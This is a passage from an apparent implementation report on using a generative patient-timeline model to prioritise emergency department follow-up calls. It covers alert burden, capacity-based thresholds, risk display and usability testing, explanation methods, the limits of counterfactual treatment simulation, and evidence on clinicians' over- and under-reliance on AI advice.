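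It also shows that two days may be too long to wait. Among the patients in that study who received no call, 533 came back within a week for any reason, and 319 of them (60%) came back within 72 hours. A call on the second day will therefore come too late for some patients. If the follow-up nurse works only on weekdays, someone who goes home on Friday evening will wait until Monday, which is longer than the department's two-day limit. Weekend cover might help more patients than a better model would.

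The nurse must also have help to offer the patient. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola et al., 2026) reviews a project at Duke in which case managers discussed a list of patients flagged by Epic's conventional readmission model. The case managers could arrange extra help for only about 25% of these patients, because staff were short and there was often no suitable service. If the clinics have no earlier appointments to offer, the department should solve that problem before it buys a forecasting model.

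### Ways of delivering a forecast

A hospital can deliver a forecast as a pop-up that staff must answer before they continue, a score they can look at when they choose, a ranked list of patients, or a message to another team. It can also attach suggested orders to any of these.

Clinicians respond more often to pop-ups than to icons alone. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits because it estimated the patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more. In half of these visits, the clinician saw a pop-up as well as an icon in the patient summary. In the other half, the clinician saw only the icon and had to hover over it to read the same message. Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk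 in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with only the icon.

The difference in what clinicians then did was smaller. They documented an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up, compared with 4% with the icon alone and 8% in the same clinics a year earlier, before the tool existed. The pop-up figure was this low because about half of the clinicians who clicked that they would assess the patient left no record of doing so. The icon alone does not seem to have increased assessments. The pop-up clearly worked better, but a hospital that counts clicks will overestimate its effect.

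Walsh and colleagues needed the clinician to act while the patient was in the room, but the follow-up nurse acts the next day, so their trial doesn't mean that the department should use a pop-up.

| Method | What it suits | Main weakness | Fit with the abdominal pain calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alert | An urgent decision that the person at the screen can make | Staff learn to dismiss it | Poor, because the doctor at the screen isn't the user |
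| Passive score | Background to a decision staff are already making | Staff overlook it | Poor, because nothing prompts a call |
| Ranked worklist | Planned work by one team | Nobody may open it | Good, if the nurse has set hours for it |
| Message to a separate team | An urgent response from staff who are elsewhere | Someone must always be on duty | Useful as a backup if nobody has opened the list by noon |

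Other hospitals have used lists and separate teams successfully. Amusa and colleagues describe a tool that ranks patients by their risk of harm from medicines, so pharmacists can see the most urgent patients first. At Duke, rapid response nurses watch a dashboard of patients at risk of sepsis. The nurses used it readily, according to interviews, though the team published no figures on how often.

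Any of these methods is more useful when it comes with a specific action. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, found that staff valued predictions that came with particular interventions. Each row of the department's list should therefore have buttons to log a call, book an appointment and request an interpreter.

### How much alerting staff tolerate

When alerts are frequent, staff stop responding to them. Amusa and colleagues report on a before-and-after study of 85,322 patients at two Duke hospitals, where software issued alerts based on the National Early Warning Score. Nurses ignored 86% of the 175,357 alerts, which averaged about four per patient and exceeded 100 a day for some patients. Other studies in the review found that staff overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

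COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, had much better results. It sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly and usually accepted them. The two projects also differed in their models and patients, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results came from alert volume alone.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of nursing research, found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. There is less evidence on how many alerts are too many. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a study in British hospitals found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts,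 than those who received fewer than 10. Busy wards produce more alerts and also leave nurses with less time, so the alerts may not be the only cause.

An override rate is also hard to interpret. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a nurse may override an alert because it is a duplicate or for a good clinical reason. Whenever a nurse skips a call, the department should ask why, using a short menu that includes "already back in hospital" and "no useful action". If nurses often choose "no useful action", the fault probably lies with the intended use rather than with the nurse.

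Staff and managers can disagree about what counts as success. In Khan and Schnipper's interviews, a member of the information systems team called an alert accepted 20% of the time "a really good" one, while clinicians complained of too many false alarms. Committee members said they prefer too many alerts to too few because they worry about missing a patient or failing an inspection. Only 4 of about 444 clinicians responded to the first invitation, and colleagues suggested the other 11 who took part, so people with strong views on alerts may be overrepresented.

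### From flags to working hours

The retrospective test produced 101 flags a quarter. At ten minutes each, these would take about 17 hours, or 42 minutes for each of the 24 flagged patients who returned and needed admission.

This calculation assumes that everyone has a phone number and answers. In Fruhan and Bills's study, only 32% of patients answered the automated call. Clinicians later phoned the 328 patients who had asked to speak to a clinician and reached 68% of them. About half of those conversations led to further work, most often help with a follow-up appointment or questions about the diagnosis.

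Suppose the department has the same proportion of missing numbers and reaches 68% of the other patients. Of the 101 flagged patients, 75 have a usable number and 51 answer. Only about 12 of the 24 who would return get to speak to the nurse. The workload is now:

- 101 records to read, at 4 minutes each: 404 minutes
- 51 conversations, at 6 minutes each: 306 minutes
- 24 patients who never answer, at 6 minutes for three attempts: 144 minutes
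- 26 patients who need help after the call, at 15 minutes each: 390 minutes

The total is 1,244 minutes, or about 21 hours. Each returning patient the nurse reaches now takes an hour and three-quarters of work. This may be optimistic, because the 68% figure comes from patients who had asked for a call. In *Early Post-discharge Telephone Follow-Up in a Psychiatric ED*, nurses who phoned within 72 hours reached one in three discharged patients. At that rate, the department would speak to about 6 of the 24 returning patients. Confirming phone numbers at the door would help nurses reach more patients without any change to the model.

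### Setting the threshold by capacity

If the nurse has only 12 hours a quarter, there is time for 72 flags at ten minutes each. With the threshold at 10%, calling patients in order of discharge until the time runs out will cover about 17 of the 24 who would return. If the department's raising the threshold to 13% produces 72 flags that include 20 of those patients, the same 12 hours will cover about three more. The nurse can't achieve this just by ranking the quarter's patients, because each call must happen within two days of discharge.

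Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, analyse this problem mathematically. They imagine 100 people who might request a service. Each has a 10% chance of requesting it without a prompt and a 60% chance with one. If the software prompts the 40 people with the highest scores, about 30 people request the service:

40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1 = 30.

If the service has 40 places, 10 stay empty, so it should prompt 60 people instead. If it has only 10 places and allocates them at random among those who ask, it should prompt 30, because prompting more would let people with less need take places from those with more.

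Filling the empty places helps more than prompting fewer people when places are scarce. In the example, which assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rank people perfectly, the first correction raises the expected number of people in need who are served from 21 to 26, while the second raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1.

In the department, the phone call is the prompt and an early clinic appointment is the limited service. If the clinic reserves ten early appointments a quarter and gives them to whoever asks first, low-risk patients may take some that high-risk patients need. The nurse and the clinic should therefore agree on the number of appointments before choosing the threshold.

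Chan and colleagues also simulated a sepsis warning system using data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. When each model used its own best threshold, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 could outperform one with an AUROC of 0.826 by up to 22.8%, because it was more accurate at the thresholds the hospital had enough staff to use. The sizes of these effects depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often staff respond to alerts, so a hospital should run the simulation with response rates from its own pilot.

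The department should set the threshold for phoning patients no lower than 10%, the level from the net-benefit calculation, even if the nurse has time for more calls. If the nurse doesn't have time to call everyone above 10%, the department should raise the threshold.

The list will average about eight names a week, but chance alone will produce 12 or more in roughly one week in ten. The department needs a plan for those weeks, such as asking a second nurse to help.

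### When one model supplies dozens of forecasts

Hospitals already produce very many predictions. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at UK HealthCare*, a 2025 presentation to the University of Kentucky's trustees, reports about 2 to 2.5 million predictions each weekday and about 1 million each weekend day. They come from six conventional Epic tools, including ones for sepsis, readmission and missed appointments. Most predictions never reach a person, but if one in 10,000 triggered a pop-up, staff would receive 200 to 250 more pop-ups each weekday.

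Even quick interruptions add up. Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large academic health system where inpatient staff received 53,106 pop-ups a month, which took about 71 hours of their time. That is about five seconds each, which suggests that staff gave many of them little thought.

Hospitals could add to the alert burden by requesting forecasts out of curiosity, because a new forecast needs no new model. Suppose a hospital approves 30 forecasts and each flags 10% of patients. If the flags were independent, 96% of patients would have at least one, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. In practice, many of the flags would fall on the same frail patients, so fewer patients would be flagged, but some might have ten flags each. If every forecast had its own list, several nurses might phone the same patient in one week.

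A committee that reviews each use separately won't notice how many interruptions staff receive in total. It should also count every interruption each group of staff receives, including drug warnings unrelated to Curiosity. It could, for example, limit nurses to ten interruptions a shift. The evidence for that number is weak, but with any limit, a department that wants a new alert must retire or redesign an old one. When several forecasts concern the same patient, the software should combine them in one row and name one person to make contact.

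### Showing a probability

The call list should give the forecast as a number. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 cancer doctors to estimate how long three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then to estimate again after seeing a forecast from an imaginary algorithm. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a reference figure.

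Before doctors saw a forecast, 55% of their survival estimates were accurate. A forecast in months raised this by 27 percentage points. A comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis", raised it by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Giving both raised it by 33 points. The researchers had centred the forecasts in months on the reference figure, so a doctor who simply copied them would be accurate. The experiment shows that doctors take in a number more readily than a comparison, but not that a real algorithm would improve their judgement. The forecasts hardly changed how often the doctors recommended palliative care or a discussion of future care.

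Risks are often easier to understand as natural frequencies (numbers of people) than as percentages. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* found five studies in which professionals estimated the probability of disease after a test more accurately when they saw frequencies. In the randomised trial *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, frequencies also made doctors more likely to choose active treatment for a hypothetical patient, so the format can affect treatment decisions as well as understanding.

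Those studies asked people to combine a test's accuracy with how common the disease was. A forecast of 12% needs no such calculation, so frequencies may help less with the individual number. They are more useful for explaining false alarms. The top of the call list could carry the sentence "Of every 100 patients on this list, about 24 return and need admission." A row for one patient could read:

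*12 in 100 chance of an emergency return with admission by June 2. Forecast made at discharge on May 3, 2:10 pm.*

A risk forecast needs to be displayed with the end date of the period it covers, because a nurse could otherwise take the figure as the risk for the coming week. If the display also gives the time of the forecast, staff can see that it doesn't include a blood result that arrived later.

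*Uncertainty.* Some of the clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* asked for confidence intervals, and some asked for clear graphics with little text. With 225 timelines, a forecast of 12% has a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%. This interval covers only random variation in sampling the timelines, but a nurse would probably take it to cover every kind of error. It would be better to show how often past patients with similar forecasts returned, for example "Among past patients here with forecasts of 10% to 15%, between 9 and 15 in 100 returned." The department would have to calculate that range from its own test. It should display the range as prominently as the forecast, since *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) cites research in which people shown a display that emphasised the average tended to disregard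 the uncertainty around it.

When a patient has no forecast, the list should display "No forecast: review the record" instead of a blank space or a zero, and give the reason, such as a failed data feed. A supplier can also withhold forecasts that are too uncertain. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* tested this with an "unsure" category. Withholding more of the uncertain predictions raised accuracy, but fewer patients received a prediction. Withheld forecasts would also give the nurse making the calls more records to review, so the department should include these reviews in the workload.

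Some patients will ask why the nurse is phoning. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 61% to 65% of cancer patients understood risks with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% understood risks with large ones. *Beyond Fracture Probability* instead recommends wording such as "12 out of 100 people like you", with a picture of 100 figures. The nurse can't show a picture over the phone, so "about 1 in 8" is probably clearer. Many patients may not want a number, and the nurse can tell them that the department phones some people to check how they are.

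### Showing whole timelines

A display built on a generative model could also let staff read the simulated futures themselves, which no conventional score can offer. Epic says it will summarise these futures into "insights" for clinicians. Akagi and colleagues suggest that a clinician could examine the simulated course of a patient who dies and assess the likely causes.

It isn't known whether reading simulated timelines improves decisions. For *InterGenEHR+* (2026), four clinicians reviewed simulated timelines of patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They rated whether the timelines were plausible and matched the requested scenarios, such as acute kidney injury. The ratings were broadly favourable, but a plausible timeline can still mislead readers about how likely it is.

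Hurricane forecasting has the same difficulty, since forecasters also simulate many possible paths. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, showed 43 students maps of possible storm tracks and asked which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose it 99.7% of the time when it lay on one of the drawn tracks, but 64% of the time when the farther rig lay on a track instead. A single line had distracted many of them from the overall pattern, and a second group of 35 students made the same mistake.

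A nurse could make a similar error. A forecast might put the chance of a return at 12% because the patient comes back in 27 of 225 timelines. After reading one in which the patient comes back with a burst appendix, the nurse may find it hard to keep in mind the 198 without a return.

Summaries cause different mistakes. In another of Padilla and colleagues' experiments, students saw either separate storm tracks or a cone that widened to show growing uncertainty about the path. Those who saw the cone were more likely to think that the storm itself was growing. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a compromise that shows the overall distribution with a few typical or unusual examples. For the patient with a 12% risk, the software could show eight timelines, including one with a return, to roughly match the forecast. Results from students judging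 storms are only a rough guide to how nurses will judge patients, so the department should start with the number alone and add timelines only if a simulation shows that they help.

### Testing the display with users

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for the usability engineering of medical devices. Under it, the manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, improves the design through repeated tests and then checks the final version. Johner Institute lists the 2015 edition among the standards that FDA recognises, and FDA has its own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). If the forecast is a medical device, following this process is mainly Epic's job. If it isn't, the hospital can still use the same steps.

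A member of the project team observes the follow-up nurse and the discharge clerk for a few shifts, noting interruptions, workarounds and the screens they already have open. The observer may find, for example, that the nurse keeps a paper list because the phone and the computer are in different rooms.

*Prototype sessions.* Nurses try a rough version of the list, one at a time, and say aloud what they think each item means. According to Outsourced Pharma (2019), the companion document IEC 62366-2 suggests that five to eight participants can reveal many of the problems. The reasoning is that if a problem affects a share p of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among n participants is

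1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A test with five participants has an 83% chance of revealing a problem that affects 30% of users, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that affects 10%. The team should fix the problems it finds and test again with new participants. To compare two designs, it can randomly assign nurses to them. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) used random assignment to compare a pop-up and a sidebar alert for heart failure treatment.

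The nurse then works through a realistic simulation of a morning's work, with a dozen invented records and a ringing phone. The records should include two patients with similar names, one with no forecast, one who has already returned to hospital, one who needs an interpreter and one with a forecast of 4% for whom a doctor requested a call. The team decides beforehand what counts as success. It records whether the nurse completes each task without help, how long it takes and every error, including those the nurse notices and corrects. If the nurse phones the wrong patient or treats a missing forecast as a low risk even once, the team should change the design. Afterwards, the team asks the nurse what led to each error.

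The handbook chapter *What is an appropriate sample size?* says that FDA expects final validation to include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, while other regulators that recognise the standard set no number. Even if none of the 15 makes a particular error, its true rate could be as high as 18%. Slides from a National Academies board suggest that testing 45 to 90 participants and questioning them thoroughly has a decent chance of revealing critical errors. Proving that a serious error is rare would take hundreds or thousands of participants.

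If the department has only two follow-up nurses, it can recruit other emergency nurses for the test or share it with nearby hospitals that plan to use the same list. The discharge clerks form a separate group because their task is different.

Patients also use the system, although they never see the screen. Volunteers, including some who need an interpreter, can take part in practice calls and then explain in their own words what the nurse advised and which symptoms mean they should return to the hospital. If several think the hospital expects them to need surgery, the script needs changing. *The effect of a telephone follow-up call for older patients* describes two trials with older emergency patients that offer a starting point. In the first, a trained nurse called patients one to three days after discharge and followed a written script.

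Training should start once the design is settled. Walsh and colleagues gave seminars for the neurologists, sent emails and made a video showing both versions of their tool, and they linked the materials from the alert. They had designed the tool with neurologists, and added a form for recording the assessment because clinicians asked for one. For the follow-up nurse and anyone who covers the role, an hour with practice cases should be enough. They need to learn what "12 in 100" refers to, what information the model lacks, what to do when there is no forecast and how to report a problem. Each person should handle several cases correctly before making real calls. If many people fail the same case after training, the team should redesign the part of the screen that the case tests.

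## Explaining a forecast and preventing over-reliance

A nurse who sees a forecast risk of 12% beside a patient's name may want to know what in the record produced the figure, whether to believe it for this patient, and what would lower the risk. People call all three answers explanations, but each needs different evidence. An analyst can find out what produced the figure by experimenting on the model. To judge whether to believe it, the hospital has to compare past forecasts for similar patients with what happened to them. Finding out what would lower the risk requires knowing the effects of treatment, which a model trained to continue records may be unable to estimate.

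Staff can mistake an explanation of a forecast for evidence that the forecast is correct, or for a guide to improving patients' health. Suppose the software gives a forecast of 12% and reports that three emergency visits last year raised it. A nurse might trust the figure more because the reason sounds sensible, but that doesn't make the figure correct. A manager might conclude that discouraging visits would keep patients well.

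### Reading the simulated timelines

Waxler and colleagues write that generative models offer "a unique form of interpretability", because clinicians can study individual timelines and see which events may lead to an outcome. At best, this could help the nurse a lot. Suppose 27 of the patient's 225 timelines contain a return with admission, and in 19 of those the patient comes back within four days with an inflamed pancreas. The nurse can phone today instead of tomorrow and ask about vomiting and pain that spreads to the back. A conventional model would give the same 12% risk without indicating when or why the patient might return.

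Timelines can also expose faults in the record or the model, such as when several of them show surgeons removing a gallbladder that was already removed in 2019. Renc and colleagues argue that reducing timelines to one number discards information about how patients get worse or recover, and they plan to display the course of events as well.

However, each timeline is a single random draw, and the month the nurse reads about will almost certainly never happen exactly as simulated. If a simulated month has 60 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 50%, the chance of that exact sequence is 0.5⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion.

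Adding details to a story makes it less likely, but people often judge the detailed version more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. For example, a patient can't be more likely to return with pancreatitis on day three than to return for any reason. A simulated illness with dates and diagnoses is also more vivid than the storm tracks that distracted students in the hurricane experiments, so it could well distract a nurse more.

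The details may also be much less accurate than the forecast itself. Curiosity's top forecast of the course of events was wrong for more than half of the Yale patients, and in Epic's own tests the model was little better than chance at predicting acute pancreatitis. So even if the nurse is right to phone this patient, expecting pancreatitis could be a mistake.

A plausible timeline doesn't show which parts of the patient's record drove the estimate either. Suppose the forecast is high mainly because a coder entered an expensive level of service for an earlier visit. The timelines would still contain blood tests, diagnoses and admissions, which tend to follow such codes in real records, but they wouldn't show that the code had raised the forecast. The review *Medical world models* (2026) adds that models built on health records need to separate changes in the patient from artefacts of what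 staff observe. If a simulated patient has no more visits, the patient may have recovered or gone to a hospital outside Cosmos.

### Finding what moved the forecast

Counting across simulated timelines avoids relying on a single draw. The software could report that 18 of the 27 simulated returns involve the pancreas, although with so few returns the model's true share could be between about 48% and 81%. Waxler and colleagues found that single events and pairs of events occurred about as often in simulated years as in real ones. This supports such summaries for large groups of patients, but it doesn't show that they are right for one patient. They also don't explain why the model makes its predictions.

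An analyst can look for the reasons behind a forecast by deleting an event from the record and running the forecast again. If the figure drops from 12% to 5% without last week's lipase result, that result affected the forecast. A drop to 8% could be chance, because with 225 simulated timelines in each run, the difference between two forecasts near 12% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 timelines per run.

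Repeated entries also make the effect of a deletion hard to interpret. If ten visits carry a code for chronic pancreatitis, deleting one of them will hardly change the forecast, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the disease doesn't matter. Deleting all ten leaves a record of a patient who takes pancreatic enzymes for no stated reason. The model may have been trained on few records like that, so its new forecast may be unreliable.

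ARES, the risk system that Renc and colleagues built on ETHOS, explains a forecast without altering the patient's record. It runs new simulations from each earlier point in the record and plots how the predicted risk changed as each token was added. For one patient who later died, the combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay rose from 41% to 56% when a lactate test was ordered. The risk then fell when the result arrived, even though the result was in the second-highest tenth of values. The model had presumably learned that doctors order this test when they are worried about a patient. Later, a code for inserting a breathing tube raised the predicted risk of intensive care to almost 100%, but Renc and colleagues acknowledge that this came too late to guide treatment.

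Readers of such a curve tend to look for the biggest jumps, some of which will be due to chance. Even if the true risk stayed near 50%, estimates from 100 timelines at each step would jump by 15 percentage points or more at about 3% of steps, or some 30 times in a record of 1,000 tokens. Renc and colleagues show this uncertainty as a shaded band. So far, the only feedback on the explanations has been informal and from emergency specialists on the team.

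*Surprise.* *Quantifying surprise in clinical care* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025) measures how unexpected each event was. A token's surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. This is the training penalty with the logarithm in base 2. A token with a probability of 50% scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.1% scores about 10. A normal blood pressure can therefore get a high score if the patient's pressure was very high an hour earlier.

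To test the measure, they removed events from the first 24 hours of intensive care patients' records and fitted new models to predict death in hospital. At the Boston hospital, the AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.848 without the most surprising 20% of events, to 0.863 without a random 20%, and to 0.866 without the least surprising 20%. Surprising events carry more information on average, but the measure can miss important ones. In a man who later received diagnoses of leukaemia and a heart attack, it flagged a low lymphocyte count but not very high troponin, a sign of heart damage. Bad news gets a low score if the model predicted it, while good news or a typing error can get a high one. The measure is more useful for finding odd entries than for explaining a 12% risk.

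SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, divides a forecast among the inputs according to how much each input changes the forecast when combined with different sets of the others. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used it to explain forecasts of long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the answers of the original, which has 141 million parameters, and applied SHAP to the smaller model instead of the original.

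Only 31% of the events that SHAP highlighted for long stays, and 27% for intensive care, were on the researchers' lists of clinically validated predictors. Huang and colleagues consider this good agreement, but they don't compare it with the agreement for randomly chosen events, and the most common matches were heart rate and blood pressure, which staff record all the time. The low percentages could mean that the explanations are poor, or that they are accurate and the model relies on the wrong things. The imitation could also process at most 2,048 events, while the average record had about 2,400. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two models as a limitation.

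Clinicians may not want explanations based on feature weights. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that doctors in pilot deployments didn't rely on these abstract weights and wanted to check the model's logic against the patient's history. Its dashboard therefore lets them open the evidence behind each risk factor. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes replacing bare risk scores with groups of similar patients whom staff can inspect. This would help nurses judge whether to believe a forecast, provided the patients are similar in ways that matter to the forecast.

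For now, these methods are more useful to the analysts than to the nurse. When the analysts use 8,000 past records to check whether the model relies on billing codes, the sampling errors largely cancel out, but the same check on one patient may show mostly noise.

### Why adding a drug to the record doesn't show what the drug does

The software can simulate from any record, so an analyst could add an antibiotic order to a patient's sequence, rerun the forecast and see whether the risk falls. The change in predicted risk can be the opposite of the antibiotic's real effect, even though the procedure resembles an experiment.

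Suppose doctors in the department worry about infection in 100 of the 1,000 patients because of something they felt when pressing on the abdomen. They give 80 of these patients an antibiotic. Curiosity receives the antibiotic orders but not the examination findings.

| Patients | Number | Return and need admission |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor worried, antibiotic given | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| Doctor worried, no antibiotic | 20 | 4 (20%) |
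| Doctor not worried, no antibiotic | 900 | 24 (2.7%) |

If the worried doctors' patients were equally ill with and without the drug, the antibiotic lowers their risk from 20% to 15%. But the model has no data on which patients worried a doctor. In its data, 12 of the 80 patients with an antibiotic order returned (15%), compared with 28 of the 920 without one (3%). If the analyst adds the order to the record of a patient who didn't have one, the forecast rises from 3% to 15%. This forecast is correct, because patients with that order do return more often, but using it to guide treatment would stop doctors from giving a drug that works.

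The simulation estimates P(return | record, antibiotic), the risk among patients with this record whom doctors chose to treat. The doctor needs P(return | record, do(antibiotic)), the risk if this patient received the antibiotic regardless of what a doctor would have chosen. The two are the same only if the record contains everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Simulating more timelines or improving calibration doesn't remove the difference between them.

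Forecasts based on real records can also mislead readers about a drug's effect. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, edited the records of patients admitted to a Tokyo hospital with Covid-19 and simulated the next seven days 256 times for each patient. When they raised C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, simulated deaths and use of the antiviral drug remdesivir both rose, because sicker patients are more likely to get the drug. When they raised creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, deaths rose but remdesivir use fell, because guidelines advised caution with the drug in such patients. Neither result measures the drug's effect, but a reader could take the first as evidence that remdesivir causes deaths and the second as evidence that it prevents them.

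Akagi and colleagues did not simulate a change of treatment, which they say requires causal modelling. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) attributes the problem to the way generative prediction models are designed. They typically represent treatments as tokens in the same stream as outcomes, so they cannot distinguish what happened to the patient from what a doctor decided. Waxler and colleagues list what-if analysis as future work, with the example "What if metformin were initiated today?", and say that it will need training aimed at estimating the effects of decisions.

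Until someone has tested such a version against randomised trials, the hospital should list treatment comparison as an excluded use in every file and prevent clinicians from editing a record and rerunning the forecast. It should also warn staff that if ordering a scan raises a patient's predicted risk, cancelling the scan won't protect the patient.

### When the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians came from 13 American states; 226 saw AI predictions with explanations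 and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from a systematically biased model.

Clinicians who saw a standard model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than clinicians working unaided, according to Patient Safety Learning (2023). Biased predictions made them 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not reduce the harm. An explanation helps only if the reader can recognise when it is wrong, which takes much of the knowledge needed to make the diagnosis.

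Even specialists follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is probably more than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be but not how often it occurs.

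More recent experiments, mostly with language models, support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors answered on their own, then saw a model's answer, then its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 45.9), and showing the reasoning didn't help (odds ratio 54.2). The confidence interval for the first odds ratio runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. Counting unchanged answers together with worse ones also hides how many doctors were misled and how many sensibly kept their own view.

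*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) is closer to the department's situation because it gave 20 radiology residents estimates of risk. The more senior residents had about a tenth of the juniors' odds of automation bias. The exact ratio could easily be wrong because the study used written cases and had so few participants, but greater experience also gave some protection in the mammogram experiment.

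*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. The finding about deference is relevant to 30-day forecasts, which are very hard to check on the day they are made.

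### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians also disregard advice that would have helped them, which researchers call under-reliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

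The doctors with access therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that did better than their colleagues. Some may have rejected good answers, while others may never have received a good answer because they asked the model poor questions. A call list removes the second problem because the nurse doesn't have to ask anything.

These experiments differ from the phone calls because a suggested diagnosis is right or wrong, whereas a forecast of 12% isn't proved wrong when the patient stays well. In the invented test, 77 of the 101 patients flagged each quarter don't return. A nurse who makes eight calls a week and finds six patients recovering at home may conclude that the list is useless and start skipping names, although the model is performing as it did in the test.

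Over-reliance is more likely with patients who are not on the list. Suppose an unflagged man rings the department two days after discharge because his pain is worse. If the nurse looks up his forecast, finds 3% and tells him to rest, the forecast has done harm, because it was made before his pain got worse and has no bearing on the advice he needs.

### Countermeasures and their evidence

Before the software shows the forecast, the nurse could read the record and note whether they would call. A list of only flagged patients would give the answer away, so the department would have to mix in a few unflagged ones. From the log, the department could then see when the forecast changed the nurse's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

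There is little evidence that having doctors commit to a decision before they see AI advice reduces over-reliance. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and made decisions before and after receiving AI advice. This design can measure how much advice changes decisions, but not whether deciding first reduces over-reliance, because the trial randomised which patient the doctors saw, not the order of judgement and advice. The doctors in the blood disease study also answered first, and biased advice was still associated with worse results. Reading extra records also takes time, so the department could have doctors decide first for one morning a month as a check.

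*Stating the limits.* The list could include the line "This forecast does not include the examination, the scan report or anything since discharge." This is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because the nurse learns what to look up. The finding that people defer more when checking is hard gives the idea some indirect support, particularly if the line makes checking easier by linking to the scan report. But nurses may stop reading a sentence they see every day, so the department should test the line by including wrong forecasts in its simulations.

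*Warning about unfamiliar patients.* Software could use the surprise measure to identify records unlike those the model learned from and advise the nurse not to rely on their forecasts. Burkhart and colleagues found that patients with many highly surprising events were more likely to die or stay long in hospital, both in Boston and in Chicago. A warning based on surprise would therefore appear most often for very sick patients, so it must send them to the nurse for review, not remove them from the list. Their results don't show that forecasts are less accurate for surprising records, because they tested surprise as a sign of important events. The department can check accuracy in its retrospective test by comparing calibration in the most surprising tenth of records with the rest. A simple rule can flag patients with no earlier visits without measuring surprise.

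*Practising with wrong forecasts.* In the mammogram experiment, readers saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the wrong ones that misled so many of them. Training nurses only on correct forecasts may also lead them to trust wrong ones. The department could instead give nurses 20 practice records, six of them with a forecast that the record clearly contradicts, such as 2% for a patient whose blood results never reached the model.

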